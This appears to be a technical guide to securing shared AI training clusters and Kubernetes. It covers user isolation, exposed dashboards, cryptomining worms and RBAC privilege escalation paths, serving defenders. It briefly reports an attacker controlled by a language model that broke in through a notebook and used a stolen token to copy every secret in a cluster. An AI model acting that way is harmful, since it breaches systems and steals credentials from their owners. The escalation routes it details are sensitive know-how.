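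### A shared dataset on the example cluster

Suppose a team of eight maintains a speech dataset. All 300 users may read it for training, but only the eight should be able to change it. The administrator creates a group called speech-editors and sets the following permissions.

| Item | Owner | Group | Mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent directory | root | root | 755 | Only root can rename or replace the dataset as a whole |
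| Dataset directory and its subdirectories | The team's data steward | speech-editors | 2775 | Everyone can list the files; editors can add and delete them |
| Files | The editor who added them | speech-editors | 664 | Everyone can read them; editors can change them |

The last three digits of a mode set permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else, in that order. Each digit is the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for running a program or entering a directory. The 2 at the front of 2775 gives new files the directory's group, speech-editors, instead of their creator's private group. The editors also need a umask of 002, because the common value of 022 would make new files read-only for the other seven.

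On Linux, permission to delete or replace a file comes from the directory that contains it, so making a file read-only does not protect it if the directory is writable.

On a cluster with the Lincoln Laboratory mask, editors can't make new files readable by everyone. A support staff member in the group must copy the files to become their owner, then grant read permission in a relaxed session. This delays each update but gives staff a chance to look at the new data before 300 people train on it.

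These permissions don't stop an intruder with root on a compute node from posing as an editor. The administrator can keep such an intruder from changing the dataset by putting it on its own filesystem, which the server shares as read-only with the login and compute nodes. The server then rejects every change from those 66 machines, whatever UID the request carries. Only one other machine can write to the filesystem, and only editors and administrators can log in to it.

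An attacker who steals an editor's login could still alter the data. The team can reduce that risk by releasing numbered versions, removing everyone's write permission from each finished version and publishing its checksums where the editors can't change them. Computing the checksums of 10 TB at 1 GB/s takes almost three hours, so it makes sense to check a version once when a project adopts it, and again if a model trained on it behaves strangely.

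## Separating users on compute nodes and the cluster network

File permissions don't protect running programs. Users can see one another's processes by default, and their programs can connect to one another's network services.

Prout and colleagues first tried to deal with this by giving users ready-made cryptographic tools, but very few adopted them. Requiring the tools would have meant endless policing, and users couldn't have added them to commercial programs whose source code they can't change. Even the established MPI libraries, which parallel programs use to exchange data between nodes, neither encrypt the data nor check who is at the other end. The team therefore relies on the system to keep users apart.

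Separating users makes collaboration and support harder. Researchers can't look at a colleague's stalled job or open the colleague's monitoring page unless the two share a group. Administrators have to maintain those groups, and support staff need special tools to see what is slowing a node down. A single team that trusts its members may reasonably skip most of these measures, but the extra work is justified on the example cluster.

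### Process lists and job records

Linux lists details of every running process, including the full command that started it, in the /proc directory. If a user types an access token as part of a command, everyone on that machine can therefore read it while the command runs. Lincoln Laboratory sets the hidepid option, which hides other users' processes. Approved support staff can run a tool called seepid that exempts their session, so they can trace a heavy load to its owner.

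This setting protected the laboratory from a Slurm flaw, CVE-2020-27746, before anyone there knew about it. Slurm can forward X11, the system that lets a program on a compute node open a window on the user's screen. The program authenticates with a secret called a magic cookie. Slurm passed this cookie to a helper program as part of its command, so the cookie appeared in /proc (Wickberg, 2020, *X11-forwarding-avoid-unsafe-use-of-magic-cookie_CVE-2020-27746.patch*). The helper normally ran only briefly, but a busy shared home directory could slow it down and give an attacker more time to read the cookie.

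According to Kaplan's *CVE-2020-27746* (2020), someone who stole the cookie might have been able to connect to the victim's X11 session, but only jobs that had requested X11 were at risk. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-27746* (2020), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue, scores the flaw at 3.7 out of 10. Slurm now puts the cookie in a temporary file that other users can't read. Lincoln Laboratory's machines already hid the helper process from other users. The flaw was minor, but hiding processes also protects against the same mistake in any other program, including users' own scripts.

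Slurm's job records, which everyone can see by default, reveal similar details. Slurm's PrivateData setting hides them. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* tells administrators to set it for both the controller and the accounting service. If they set it only for the controller, the queue looks private, but users can still look up each other's old jobs.

Slurm 25.11, released in November 2025, added another way for these records to leak. The controller can now publish statistics for monitoring software, including the number of jobs each named user has running or waiting. SchedMD's *Metrics Guide* says reading them requires no login by default. Setting PrivateData limits access to root and Slurm's service account, so it may also cut off the site's monitoring. Administrators can restore monitoring by opening the statistics to everyone again or, more safely, by naming the accounts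 that may read them and requiring a token.

### SSH sessions and temporary files

Users sometimes need to log in to a compute node to see why a job is slow. Without a restriction, they could log in to any of the 64 nodes and run programs next to other people's jobs. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes a module that admits users only to nodes where they have a running job. The module also places the SSH session inside that job, so the job's resource limits apply to the session and Slurm ends the session when the job ends. Someone with a stolen login can then reach only the nodes that the account's jobs are using.

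Refusing SSH logins to compute nodes is easier than confining the sessions that are allowed. In *pam_slurm_adopt*, Ratnasamy (2026) reported that one site refused SSH to nodes where the user had no job, but that a session on a permitted node could exceed the job's resources and stayed open after the job ended. Another common login module, pam_systemd, conflicts with Slurm's, and SchedMD warns that multi-factor authentication may also stop sessions from joining their jobs. A site can avoid the authentication problem by requiring multiple factors only at the login nodes, which the draft of SP 800-234 allows.

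File names that remain visible in shared temporary directories are a smaller leak, though a name may mention a project or a patient group. Slurm can now give each job a private copy of these directories and delete it when the job ends. SchedMD's *Namespace Plugins* describes two plugins that do this. By default, they cover /tmp and /dev/shm but not /var/tmp, another directory where Prout and colleagues found exposed names. NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, added /var/tmp and one more directory. Its administrator confirmed that two jobs on the same node could not see each other's files, according to SchedMD's *Seeking advice on using CloneNSScript and SLURM_NS to modify a namespace* (2025).

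The newer plugin, namespace/linux, arrived with Slurm 25.11 and can also give each job its own process list. This is stricter than hidepid because a job can't see the same user's other jobs. Login nodes still need hidepid, since people work there outside any job. Jacobsen says SchedMD will concentrate future development on this plugin, but early versions were unreliable. *We are pleased to announce the availability of Slurm version 25.11.5* (Garey, 2026) lists April fixes for several bugs that made it unstable. Changing the plugin's settings can disrupt running jobs, so administrators should do it during planned maintenance.

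### GPUs and the data left on them

Linux represents each GPU as a device file, and a program has to open that file to use the GPU. When Slurm assigns a GPU, Lincoln Laboratory changes the file's permissions so that only the job owner's private group can open it. Other users on the node can't see that GPU.

Slurm's own control for this, ConstrainDevices, blocks a job from opening GPUs it didn't request. It can fail unnoticed because jobs can still run normally without it. Mage (2025) reported in *slurm doesn't constrain devices due to ebpf log memory error* that after a change in the Linux kernel, Slurm versions older than 23.02.4 no longer restricted GPUs. An administrator can test the control by requesting one GPU and counting how many the job can access, and should repeat the test after every Slurm or kernel update.

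A newer feature of the namespace/linux plugin, which gives each job its own set of user IDs (a user namespace), can cause the same failure. Inside a user namespace, Slurm needs a kernel permission called a BPF token to restrict devices, and Linux has offered these tokens only since version 6.9. If a job has no token, code in *task cgroup devices*, part of Slurm's source, skips the restriction and notes this only in a log. SchedMD's *namespace.yaml* describes a setting for older kernels that restricts devices for the job as a whole but not for its individual steps, which is enough to keep users apart because all the steps of a job belong to one person. A site that doesn't need user namespaces should leave them off, because the private directories and process lists work without them.

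Even with access restrictions in place, the previous job's data stays in a GPU's memory and registers because, as Prout and colleagues point out, the GPU cannot detect a change of user. For a training job, that data could include model weights or a batch of confidential text. The laboratory clears each GPU in the node epilog script, using the GPU manufacturer's procedure. If the clearing fails, the script should report an error so that Slurm takes the node out of service.

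Slurm can also divide one GPU among several jobs, in portions called shards. A new setting described in SchedMD's manual gives each shard a proportional memory limit, so with four shards on an 80 GB GPU, each gets 20 GB. The setting requires Linux 6.14 or later and a suitable driver. The limit is a quota that keeps one job from using up another's memory. The jobs still run on the same GPU at the same time, so confidential work should have a whole GPU or a hardware partition.

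### A firewall that checks users

*Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2016) describes a firewall that decides whether to allow a connection based on who owns the programs at each end. An ordinary firewall decides by machine address and port number, which doesn't work on a research cluster because Slurm may place any user's program on any node and the program may use any port above 1023.

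Suppose a researcher with UID 1032 serves a web page from a compute node to monitor her training job, and a user with UID 1047 tries to open it from a login node.

1. The Linux kernel on the compute node holds the first packet of the new connection and passes it to the firewall program.
2. The firewall program sends queries to a small identity service on each of the two machines. Each service finds the process at its end of the connection and returns the process's owner and groups.
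3. The firewall program compares the answers. Here the owners are 1032 and 1047, and they share no suitable group, so it discards the packet and notifies the sending machine, which stops retrying.
4. If the researcher opens the page herself, the owners match and the packet passes. The kernel remembers the connection and lets all later packets through without another check.

The firewall also allows a connection if the connecting user belongs to the primary group of the receiving program. Each user's primary group is normally private, so services are private by default. To share the page with her project, the researcher switches her session to the project's group before she submits the job. The firewall exempts system services and the ports that Linux reserves for root. This would exempt a web portal, so the portal described in *MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues,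 2017) performs the same check itself.

The firewall also keeps two users' programs from accidentally connecting to each other and corrupting each other's data if both users choose the same port number.

The checks slow down only new connections. In the 2016 tests, large transfers took the same time with and without the firewall. Opening 1,000 connections and sending one byte over each took about 90% longer, and the delay grew sharply once eight or more threads did this at once. A training job usually opens its connections at the start and keeps them for days, so the firewall would barely affect it, though very large jobs may start slowly. If all 512 GPU processes on the example cluster connected to one another at once, each node would receive about 2,000 new connections on average, and by default the kernel queues only 1,024 waiting packets and drops any that arrive while the queue is full.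 A site should test its largest jobs before turning the firewall on everywhere.

### What gets past the firewall

The main gap is InfiniBand, a fast network that connects nodes in many AI clusters. It allows remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards copy data between two machines' memories without involving the kernel. The firewall works in the kernel, so this traffic bypasses it. Most RDMA programs first exchange connection details over ordinary TCP, which the firewall can block, but a program that uses InfiniBand's own connection manager avoids the check completely. Using it takes deliberate effort, so the firewall still prevents most accidental contact, but it won't stop a malicious user who knows the network well.

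The firewall handles UDP, a protocol without lasting connections, less well than TCP. A program may send one UDP message and exit before the identity service can find the program's owner, in which case the firewall drops the message even though it is legitimate. The firewall also doesn't filter abstract Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine.

The design also depends on every node reporting user identities correctly. The identity services accept each other's responses because they come from ports reserved for root, so an intruder with root on one compute node could report that any connection belongs to UID 1032. The shared filesystem has the same weakness.

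Slurm has no equivalent of this firewall. SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11* lists filesystem, process and user namespaces for the new plugin, but no network namespace. Lincoln Laboratory has published its code, and SANS's *Network Segmentation of Users on Multi-User Servers and Networks* describes another system with the same aim. A site can build on this work, but it has to maintain software that can block every job on the cluster if it fails. The example cluster should adopt the process, SSH and GPU measures first, because they mostly need existing Linux and Slurm settings.

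### How many users per node

Many of these leaks require two users on the same node. By default, schedulers place jobs from several users on one node, which keeps more of the hardware busy. But if one job uses up the node's memory, all the jobs there can fail.

A user can request exclusive nodes for a job, but this wastes capacity when someone runs many small jobs. Lincoln Laboratory therefore assigns each node to one user at a time. If that user's first job leaves GPUs free, only their later jobs can use them. Slurm's ExclusiveUser setting does this. Slurm can also limit a node to jobs from one group or project, according to SchedMD's *Multi-Category Security (MCS) Guide*.

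The table shows how many of the example cluster's 64 nodes different workloads would occupy.

| Workload | Shared nodes | One job per node | One user per node | One team per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 users in 8 equal teams, each with one single-GPU job | 8 | 64 | 64 | 8 |
| 8 users, each with eight single-GPU jobs | 8 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| One job with 32 GPUs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With one user per node, at most 64 of the 300 users can run jobs at once. If each of those 64 needs a single GPU, the cluster uses 64 of its 512 GPUs, or 12.5%, while the other 236 users may have to wait. The policy wastes almost no GPU capacity on large training jobs, but it wastes a lot when each student in a class needs only one GPU.

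The best arrangement for the example cluster is a mixture of shared and single-user nodes. Eight shared nodes could serve 64 people with single-GPU jobs, protected by private directories, GPU restrictions and clearing. The other 56 nodes could each go to one user at a time, and projects with confidential data should run only there. Teams whose members already share their files could also share nodes. Administrators should base this sharing on Slurm's groups or accounts and not on free-text labels, because Slurm doesn't check who may use a label unless the site adds its own rule. Since version 26.05, Slurm's accounting output shows which sharing options each job used, so administrators can check that confidential jobs ran alone.

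Root access is still dangerous when a user has a node to themselves. A user who gains it through a kernel flaw has no other users' programs to spy on, but can still read the MUNGE key and pose as other users to the file server. The process and network measures are also still necessary because users share the login nodes and the network.

### Containers without root

AI researchers often package their software in containers because changing one library can easily break a Python environment. Docker, the best-known container system, is designed for users with root privileges. Those privileges are normal on a laptop or a company's own server, but on a shared cluster they would let ordinary users bypass every measure described so far.

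Research clusters therefore use systems such as Apptainer (formerly Singularity), Charliecloud and Shifter, which run a container with the user's own rights. Lincoln Laboratory compared the three and chose Apptainer for its features and wide adoption. The laboratory's users must build their containers on a computer where they have administrator rights and then copy the finished file to the cluster. The researcher's program keeps UID 1032 inside the container, so the file permissions, process hiding, GPU restrictions and firewall all still apply to it.

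These containers package software but do little to isolate it. They use the node's network and often its local and shared filesystems. If the researcher downloads a container with a malicious library, the library can read the SSH keys in her home directory, alter her checkpoints and connect to her other jobs. A kernel flaw is just as dangerous inside such a container as outside it.

Containers also become a security risk as they age. Prout and colleagues found that users copy and modify them until shared directories fill with old containers that have outdated, vulnerable libraries and that nobody remembers the purpose of. The laboratory prefers to install common software once in a shared directory, where one update reaches everyone, but it supports containers for teams that need them.

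## Closing exposed Kubernetes control planes and dashboards

On a typical Slurm cluster, outsiders need an SSH login before they can run anything. Kubernetes accepts commands over the network through several services, and a careless owner can leave some of them open without a login. Anyone on the internet who finds an open one may be able to start containers.

### What a stranger finds at each entrance

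The API server is the main entry point to a Kubernetes cluster. If a request carries no credentials, Kubernetes can reject it or assign it to a built-in user called system:anonymous. Wiz's *Cluster anonymous access* explains that this user has few permissions by default, such as reading the cluster's version number, so a public API server that accepts anonymous requests is not a problem in itself. But if someone grants extra permissions to this user or its group, people without credentials can read information from the cluster and possibly change its configuration, according to Datadog's *Unauthenticated privileged access to Kubernetes API Server*.

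The kubelet on each machine has its own interface. Trend Micro's *The Fault in Our kubelets* describes how a caller can use it to list the machine's pods and run commands in them. In 2021 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, noted that the kubelet accepted anonymous requests by default. Kubernetes' standard installer, kubeadm, disables anonymous access, but administrators who build a cluster by hand have to disable it themselves. Commands sent straight to a kubelet also do not appear in the API server's log.

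| Entrance | What an anonymous visitor gets under safe, common settings | What the visitor gets under careless settings |
|---|---|---|
| API server | The version number and a few status pages | Whatever someone has granted to anonymous users, up to full control |
| Kubelet | Nothing | A list of the machine's pods, and the ability to run commands in them |
| etcd database | Nothing without a client certificate | The cluster's whole state, including stored passwords and tokens |
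| Kubernetes dashboard | No connection from outside | Everything the dashboard's service account may do |
| Kubeflow dashboard | No connection from outside | New notebooks and pipelines that run containers of the visitor's choice |
| Ray, a system for distributing machine-learning work | No connection from outside | The ability to run any Python program as a job |

Other components can also be exposed by accident. An ingress controller directs outside web traffic to services in the cluster. The popular NGINX version also runs an internal service that checks new routing rules, and normally only the API server contacts it. In March 2025, researchers at Wiz disclosed flaws that let anyone who could reach this service run code in the controller. API server permissions don't prevent this attack, because the attacker's request never passes through the API server. In *IngressNightmare*, Censys,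 which scans the internet for exposed systems, counted just under 5,000 hosts where the service seemed to face the internet, but it could not tell how many were vulnerable.

### The dashboard and Kubeflow campaigns

Attackers were using open consoles to mine cryptocurrency by 2018, when someone installed a miner through a console that Tesla had left without a password. Sophos' *Microsoft Azure users leave front door open for cryptomining crooks* cites that case and dates a much larger campaign to April 2020. Microsoft's *Detect large-scale cryptocurrency mining attack against Kubernetes clusters* reports that the attacker in that campaign placed a mining container on tens of clusters within two hours and configured each cluster to keep ten copies running.

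The logs showed that the general Kubernetes dashboard, a web page for managing a cluster, had created the containers under its own service account. The attacker had also used that account to list the clusters' secrets. Microsoft considered three explanations: the dashboard was exposed to the internet, the attacker had reached it from a compromised container inside the cluster, or someone had opened it with valid credentials. Microsoft had detected an internet-facing dashboard on some of the attacked clusters, which pointed to the first explanation. Exposure alone would not have let the attacker deploy containers on a cluster with role-based access control enabled, because the dashboard's account has too few permissions by default.

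A second campaign began the same month, through Kubeflow. Its dashboard sits behind a gateway that by default accepts only internal connections. Users are supposed to reach the dashboard by port forwarding, which tunnels their traffic through the API server. Some owners had changed the gateway's type to a load balancer, which gave it a public address and let anyone open the dashboard and start containers. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* suggests that they did this for convenience, so that they could open the dashboard directly.

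Microsoft inferred this route from what the victims had in common. The same mining image had appeared on tens of clusters. Most of them ran Kubeflow, and many had a namespace called "anonymous", the default name Kubeflow suggests to a first-time visitor. Once inside, an attacker could start a notebook server from their own image or run code in a genuine notebook, whose service account could create containers in its namespace. Microsoft attributes the spread within the clusters to that service account. The evidence for this step is less clear, because a later Microsoft post says only that attackers might have used notebooks.

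Microsoft told owners to search their pods for the malicious image and to confirm that the gateway had no public address. The campaign peaked in June 2020 and subsided after the warning, according to The Record's *Microsoft ML infrastructure under attack from cryptomining gangs again* (2021).

The attackers returned at the end of May 2021. *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) reports that mining pods appeared on many clusters simultaneously, which suggests that the attackers had scanned for open dashboards in advance and saved a list. This time they used Kubeflow's pipeline feature, which runs each step of a pipeline in a container whose image the pipeline's creator chooses. Every cluster received at least one pod for mining on CPUs and another for mining on GPUs. The attackers also ran a container that reported the available hardware.

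Weizman, who investigated the attack at Microsoft, says that these pods used legitimate images from the official account of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and that each container's startup command launched the mining. The Record instead described the software as a modified version of TensorFlow. Microsoft had advised owners in 2020 to allow only trusted images, but a rule that trusted TensorFlow's official images would have let these pods through. Weizman therefore recommends listing every pod that uses a TensorFlow image and inspecting its startup command, which is tedious on a cluster where most of the legitimate work also uses TensorFlow.

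Keeping the consoles off the internet or requiring a login would have blocked the access Microsoft describes in all three campaigns. Tighter permissions would have helped most against the first campaign. They are a weaker defence for Kubeflow because it needs permission to start containers.

### Worms that look for AI services

More recent attackers have automated both the search and the break-in. In March 2024 the security company Oligo revealed a campaign against Ray, which runs jobs for anyone who can reach it unless the owner adds protection. Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* describes a second campaign in which compromised Ray clusters attacked others. According to Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure*, the intruders stole AI models and datasets, capped their use of processors and GPUs at about 60%, and hid the GPU load from Ray's own statistics. An administrator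 who looks for miners by watching for unusually high load could easily miss such an attack.

Oligo has since linked that campaign to mining infrastructure dating back to 2020 and to TeamPCP, a group that became known in early 2026 for compromising widely used software (Mascellino, 2026, *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation*). If Oligo is right, people who started by stealing computing time moved on to more damaging attacks.

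SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes a worm that SentinelOne's researchers found on 28 April 2026. It removes TeamPCP's tools from infected machines and then collects credentials, but does no mining. When it finds a Kubernetes API server that requires no login, it copies the stored secrets without installing anything, so the owner may never see a suspicious pod. If it lands in a pod, it uses the pod's service account to look for more secrets and tries to break out to the host machine. When an address responds, the worm also scans the other 255 in the same block, so a forgotten test server can lead it to a production cluster there.

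CAI, a worm reported in July 2026, attacks exposed Kubernetes API servers, kubelets and etcd databases, as well as Ray, Docker and the Redis database. The security company Hunt.io first saw the worm's infrastructure on 15 June, according to the Russian-language news report *Захватить Kubernetes и выгнать соседей* (Antipov, 2026). Over the next three weeks, the worm's operator moved from tests to real attacks. CAI installs a cryptocurrency miner, a hidden remote connection and a program that steals secrets, and it deletes the tools of both TeamPCP and PCPJack. Logs from its control servers show attempted break-ins, and payments to its cryptocurrency wallets confirmed several infections. Several is a small number for a worm with so many kinds of target, but Hunt.io found it early.

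NadMesh, another botnet from July, deliberately looks for AI systems. XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* reports that it uses Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find tools such as Ollama, which runs language models, and queues them ahead of random addresses. It also probes the usual ports of the API server, kubelet and etcd, and rescans promising targets every 15 minutes. A console exposed for only an afternoon may therefore still be found.

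These attackers have more exposed systems to find each year. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July 2026 that Censys had seen the number of internet-facing copies of Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, rise 169% over nine months. Attackers also still target Docker. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet, built around an AI agent, that spreads through exposed Docker services.

### How many API servers are open

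Headlines about exposed Kubernetes clusters often group servers that merely respond to unknown clients with servers that let those clients perform actions on them.

The server's response code, read together with the request, shows whether the cluster is open to strangers. Code 401 means the server requires proof of identity. Code 403 means it treated the caller as some user, possibly the anonymous one, and refused that particular request. Code 200 means the request succeeded, which is normal for a request for the version number. But if a stranger requests the cluster's secrets and gets code 200, the cluster is open.

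*Over 380 000 open Kubernetes API servers* (2022), from Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet, counted servers that disclosed their version, which were 84% of all those it could identify. Shadowserver noted that this did not make them vulnerable. The company Cyble reported more than 900,000 exposed servers, but most had refused the request with code 403, according to Tech Newsday's *Over 900,000 Kubernetes Found Exposed On The Internet*. The longest series of counts comes from a security researcher's hobby project, which ended when Censys withdrew free access to its data (raesene, *A final Kubernetes Censys*, 2024).

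| Date | Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 to February 2021 | Unit 42 | Exposed API servers in misconfigured clusters | 6,400 |
| 2021 | Censys | API servers with no authentication at all | Over 500 |
| May 2022 | Shadowserver | API servers that disclosed their version | 381,645 |
| August 2022 | raesene | Hosts that disclosed their version | 842,350 |
| February 2024 | raesene | Hosts that disclosed their version | 1,626,249 |
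| March 2025 | Censys | API servers with no authentication at all | 60 to 70 |

If the last two rows are roughly comparable, only about one in 25,000 of the servers that answer is completely open. The number that answer nearly doubled in 18 months, largely because the big cloud providers put API servers on the internet by default, but completely open servers became much rarer between 2021 and March 2025. The last figure excludes servers that grant anonymous users some extra permissions, as well as kubelets and dashboards. Unit 42 found 1,030 exposed kubelets, and 83,902 secret keys across the kubelets and API servers.

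Granting permissions to the anonymous user takes only one new RBAC rule, and a developer tired of "forbidden" errors might add it without realising that it applies to anyone on the internet. Censys argues that nobody opens an API server by accident, because it takes deliberate changes to startup settings, but that is true of switching off authentication altogether, not of adding an RBAC rule.

A public API server carries some risk even if it gives anonymous users no access to cluster resources. Attackers can use its version number to choose which flaws to try, and a token stolen from a pod or laptop works from anywhere. If the server accepts connections only from the organisation's network, the thief also needs a way into that network.

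### Closing the entrances and keeping them closed

Most of these exposures began when someone made their own work easier. Each step below therefore needs to come with a convenient alternative to the access it removes, or the system's owner will eventually reverse it.

The administrator of the 16-node example cluster should scan all the organisation's public addresses from a machine with no special access, such as a rented server. The scan should cover the API server, kubelet and etcd ports and any web consoles, including those in cloud accounts that individual teams opened. Shadowserver sends free daily reports to network owners, but the network owner for rented cloud addresses may be the cloud provider. These reports contain so many harmless findings that people are tempted to stop reading them. Shadowserver's *Accessible Kubernetes API Server Report*, for example, rates every server that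 discloses its version as high severity. Recording an owner and a reason for each public address makes new ones easier to spot.

**Private endpoints** give the API server an address that only the organisation's own network can reach. Owners usually have to choose this option themselves, since Learnk8s found that the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google all default to a public endpoint. Firewalls should also allow only the control plane to reach etcd, and only the API server and monitoring to reach the kubelets. Organisations come under pressure to restore public access when release tools hosted elsewhere can no longer connect or engineers' VPNs fail at night. A release tool that runs inside the cluster and fetches changes itself needs no incoming connection. If the organisation must admit a few outside addresses, each should have an expiry date, because temporary exceptions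 tend to accumulate.

**Dashboards should sit behind a gateway with a login.** Weizman advises owners who must expose Kubeflow to require authentication, for example through the organisation's existing login service. Port forwarding is safer than an open gateway, but some Kubeflow owners abandoned it in 2020 because it was awkward. A user can also expose the forwarded port to every computer that can reach theirs, as Censys demonstrated with the ingress controller. A normal web address with single sign-on removes most of the reason to open the gateway or share a forwarded port. If owners still want to switch off the login for a demonstration or an outside partner, a guest account that expires the next day is a better option.

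Administrators should turn off anonymous access on both the API server and the kubelets. On the API server, this can break load balancers that check its health without logging in, and the quickest fix is to turn anonymous access back on. Recent versions of Kubernetes can instead limit anonymous requests to named paths, so health checks keep working while everything else requires credentials. *Let's talk about anonymous access to Kubernetes* (raesene, 2023) reports that most major distributions leave anonymous access on. Some managed services don't let customers change the setting. On those services, administrators should regularly search the RBAC rules for any that mention the anonymous user or its group, and delete those that go beyond the defaults.

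Cloud security tools can raise an alert when a service becomes public, such as a new public load balancer or an exposed Kubeflow dashboard. An alert may not be enough, since Microsoft's exposure warning had been triggered on some of the clusters attacked in April 2020. A policy that rejects unapproved public load balancers prevents the mistake from taking effect. Approval has to be quick, or teams will ask for a blanket exemption the first time the policy delays a product launch.

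A second kind of alert detects anonymous users testing their permissions. Elastic's *Kubernetes Potential Endpoint Permission Enumeration Attempt by Anonymous User Detected* describes a rule that flags a series of failed anonymous requests to different parts of the API server. It is best to add this rule after moving the API server to a private address, because routine internet scans of a public server could trigger it so often that staff mute it. Once the server is private, an alert means that someone is already inside the network.

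## Granting permissions in Kubernetes

The API server rejects requests without valid credentials. Role-based access control (RBAC) rules then determine what each authenticated person or program may do. A careless rule can give one pod's service account more permissions than any employee has.

### How the API server decides

Suppose a data scientist asks the API server to delete a pod called eval-7 in the namespace "research". The server gets her user name and groups from her credentials. It then checks whether a binding gives her or one of her groups a rule that allows the action "delete" on pods in "research". It allows the request if it finds such a binding and refuses it otherwise.

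Roles contain the rules, but have no effect until a binding assigns them to someone. A Role belongs to one namespace, while a ClusterRole can apply anywhere. A RoleBinding grants rights only in its namespace, and a ClusterRoleBinding grants them across the cluster. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that a RoleBinding can also refer to a ClusterRole, but grants its rights only in the binding's namespace. An administrator can therefore write one ClusterRole for data scientists and reuse it in five namespaces. A reviewer can't tell from the ClusterRole alone whether its holder may delete pods in one namespace or in all of them.

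RBAC rules can only add permissions, so an administrator can't write one that cancels another or that lets a group delete pods but excludes an intern in that group. Even if the intern's own binding allows only reading, she can delete pods because the group can. To take away a permission, the administrator has to find every binding that grants it. Exceptions belong in admission policies, which inspect a request's contents after RBAC has allowed it and can still reject it.

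### Permissions that amount to more than they say

| Permission | What the holder can do with it |
|---|---|
| Create pods | Run code as any service account in the namespace and read the namespace's secrets |
| Read secrets | Use every stored password and token; even "list" returns the contents, not just the names |
| Create service account tokens | Act as any service account in the namespace without starting a pod |
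| Impersonate | Send requests as another user, group or service account |
| Bind | Assign a role with rights the holder lacks |
| Escalate | Add rights the holder lacks to a role |
| Wildcard on all actions and objects | All of the above, and anything that new software adds later |
| Node proxy, even read-only | Run commands in containers on any machine within reach |

Administrators can easily underestimate the permission to create pods. Each pod's specification names a service account, and RBAC has no separate permission for using a particular one, so a user who can create pods in a namespace can run them under any service account there. Permission to create jobs or deployments is just as powerful, because Kubernetes creates their pods with whichever account the user named.

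The "bind" and "escalate" permissions are dangerous because they disable checks against privilege escalation. Normally, someone allowed to edit roles can't add rights they don't have, and someone allowed to create bindings can't assign a role more powerful than their own. Gusev (2026), in *PodGroup, skopeo, and the RBAC verb that skips escalation checks*, describes how "escalate" disables the check on editing roles. According to Datadog's *RBAC roles allow privilege escalation*, "bind" disables the check on assigning them. A wildcard over all actions on cluster roles grants both permissions without naming them.

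### Read-only access to the node proxy

Monitoring tools read measurements through the kubelet interface, which can also run commands in containers. Until recently, one permission, nodes/proxy, covered almost all of that interface. Administrators routinely gave monitoring tools only the permission's read action, "get", which looked harmless.

In early 2026, security researchers showed that the "get" permission is enough to run commands. Kubernetes (2026) explains in its announcement of finer kubelet permissions that the kubelet can run commands over a WebSocket, a two-way connection that always opens with a read request. The kubelet checks that the caller may read, but doesn't check again before running the command. Someone who takes over a monitoring agent with this permission can therefore run commands in any pod on the machines the agent can reach. Dozens of widely used Helm charts (packages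 for installing software on Kubernetes) grant the permission by default.

Kubernetes has kept this behaviour, and its page on ways to bypass the API server now warns that "get" on nodes/proxy is not a read-only permission. Firewalls help less than usual here because they have to let monitoring tools through, and those tools have this permission.

Narrower permissions can replace nodes/proxy, such as nodes/metrics for measurements and nodes/pods for the list of pods. None of them lets the holder run commands. They were optional in Kubernetes 1.32, on by default from 1.33 and permanent from 1.36, released in April 2026. Upgrading does not remove nodes/proxy from existing roles, and the kubelet still accepts it so that existing tools keep working. An old monitoring role is therefore as dangerous on version 1.36 as before. Administrators have to find these roles, replace the permission and check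 that monitoring still works. Tools that fetch container logs directly from the kubelet still need nodes/proxy, so they should fetch the logs through the API server instead.

### A role for data scientists

Suppose the example cluster's data scientists share the namespace "research". Their role allows every action on pods there, including opening a shell in a running pod. The role has no rules covering secrets or other namespaces.

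An administrator has also installed a release tool in "research", because finished models come from there. The tool deploys models for several product teams, so its service account, model-release, can create and update deployments in every namespace and read every secret.

1. A data scientist creates a pod in "research" that names model-release as its service account. She may create pods there, so the API server accepts it.
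2. The kubelet puts a token for model-release into the pod.
3. Her program presents this token. The API server now treats it as model-release and applies that account's rights instead of hers.
4. The program can read every product team's storage passwords. It can also create a deployment in the GPU operator's namespace, where pods may have full access to their machine, and so become root on any of the 16 machines.

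She could also skip the first two steps by opening a shell in the release tool's own pod and copying the token from there. Anyone who steals her login could do the same.

| Item | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists' role | Every action on pods in "research" | Create, list and delete pods there, and read their logs |
| Home of model-release | "research" | A new namespace, "release", where only two administrators may create pods |
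| Rights of model-release | Create and update deployments and read secrets everywhere | Update named deployments in the product teams' namespaces |
| Service account of pods in "research" | Any account in the namespace | One account with no rights, and no token in the pod |

Moving the account is the most important change, because a pod can use only service accounts from its own namespace. An admission policy has to enforce the last row. This policy protects the team when someone later creates another powerful account in "research" without considering the data scientists.

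The release tool can still choose which service account a model server runs under, so the product teams' namespaces shouldn't contain powerful accounts either. RBAC also doesn't record who created a pod, so the data scientists can still delete one another's pods. If that is unacceptable, each team needs its own namespace.

### Service account tokens

A pod's token is a file that any program in the container can normally read and copy.

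On 29 May 2026, the security company Sysdig observed an attacker controlled by a language model break in through a vulnerable marimo notebook and use a stolen service account token to copy every secret in the cluster. A patch would have prevented the break-in, but the token gave access to every secret only because its account had permission to read them all, which a notebook rarely needs.

Kubernetes used to create tokens that never expire and store them as secrets, and administrators can still create such tokens by hand. The tokens it now puts into pods are nominally valid for about an hour, and the kubelet renews them. They also stop working once their pod is gone. However, some older programs read the token file only at startup, so by default the API server keeps these tokens valid for up to a year. The audit log marks requests that rely on this extension, and the administrator can turn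 it off once no such requests appear.

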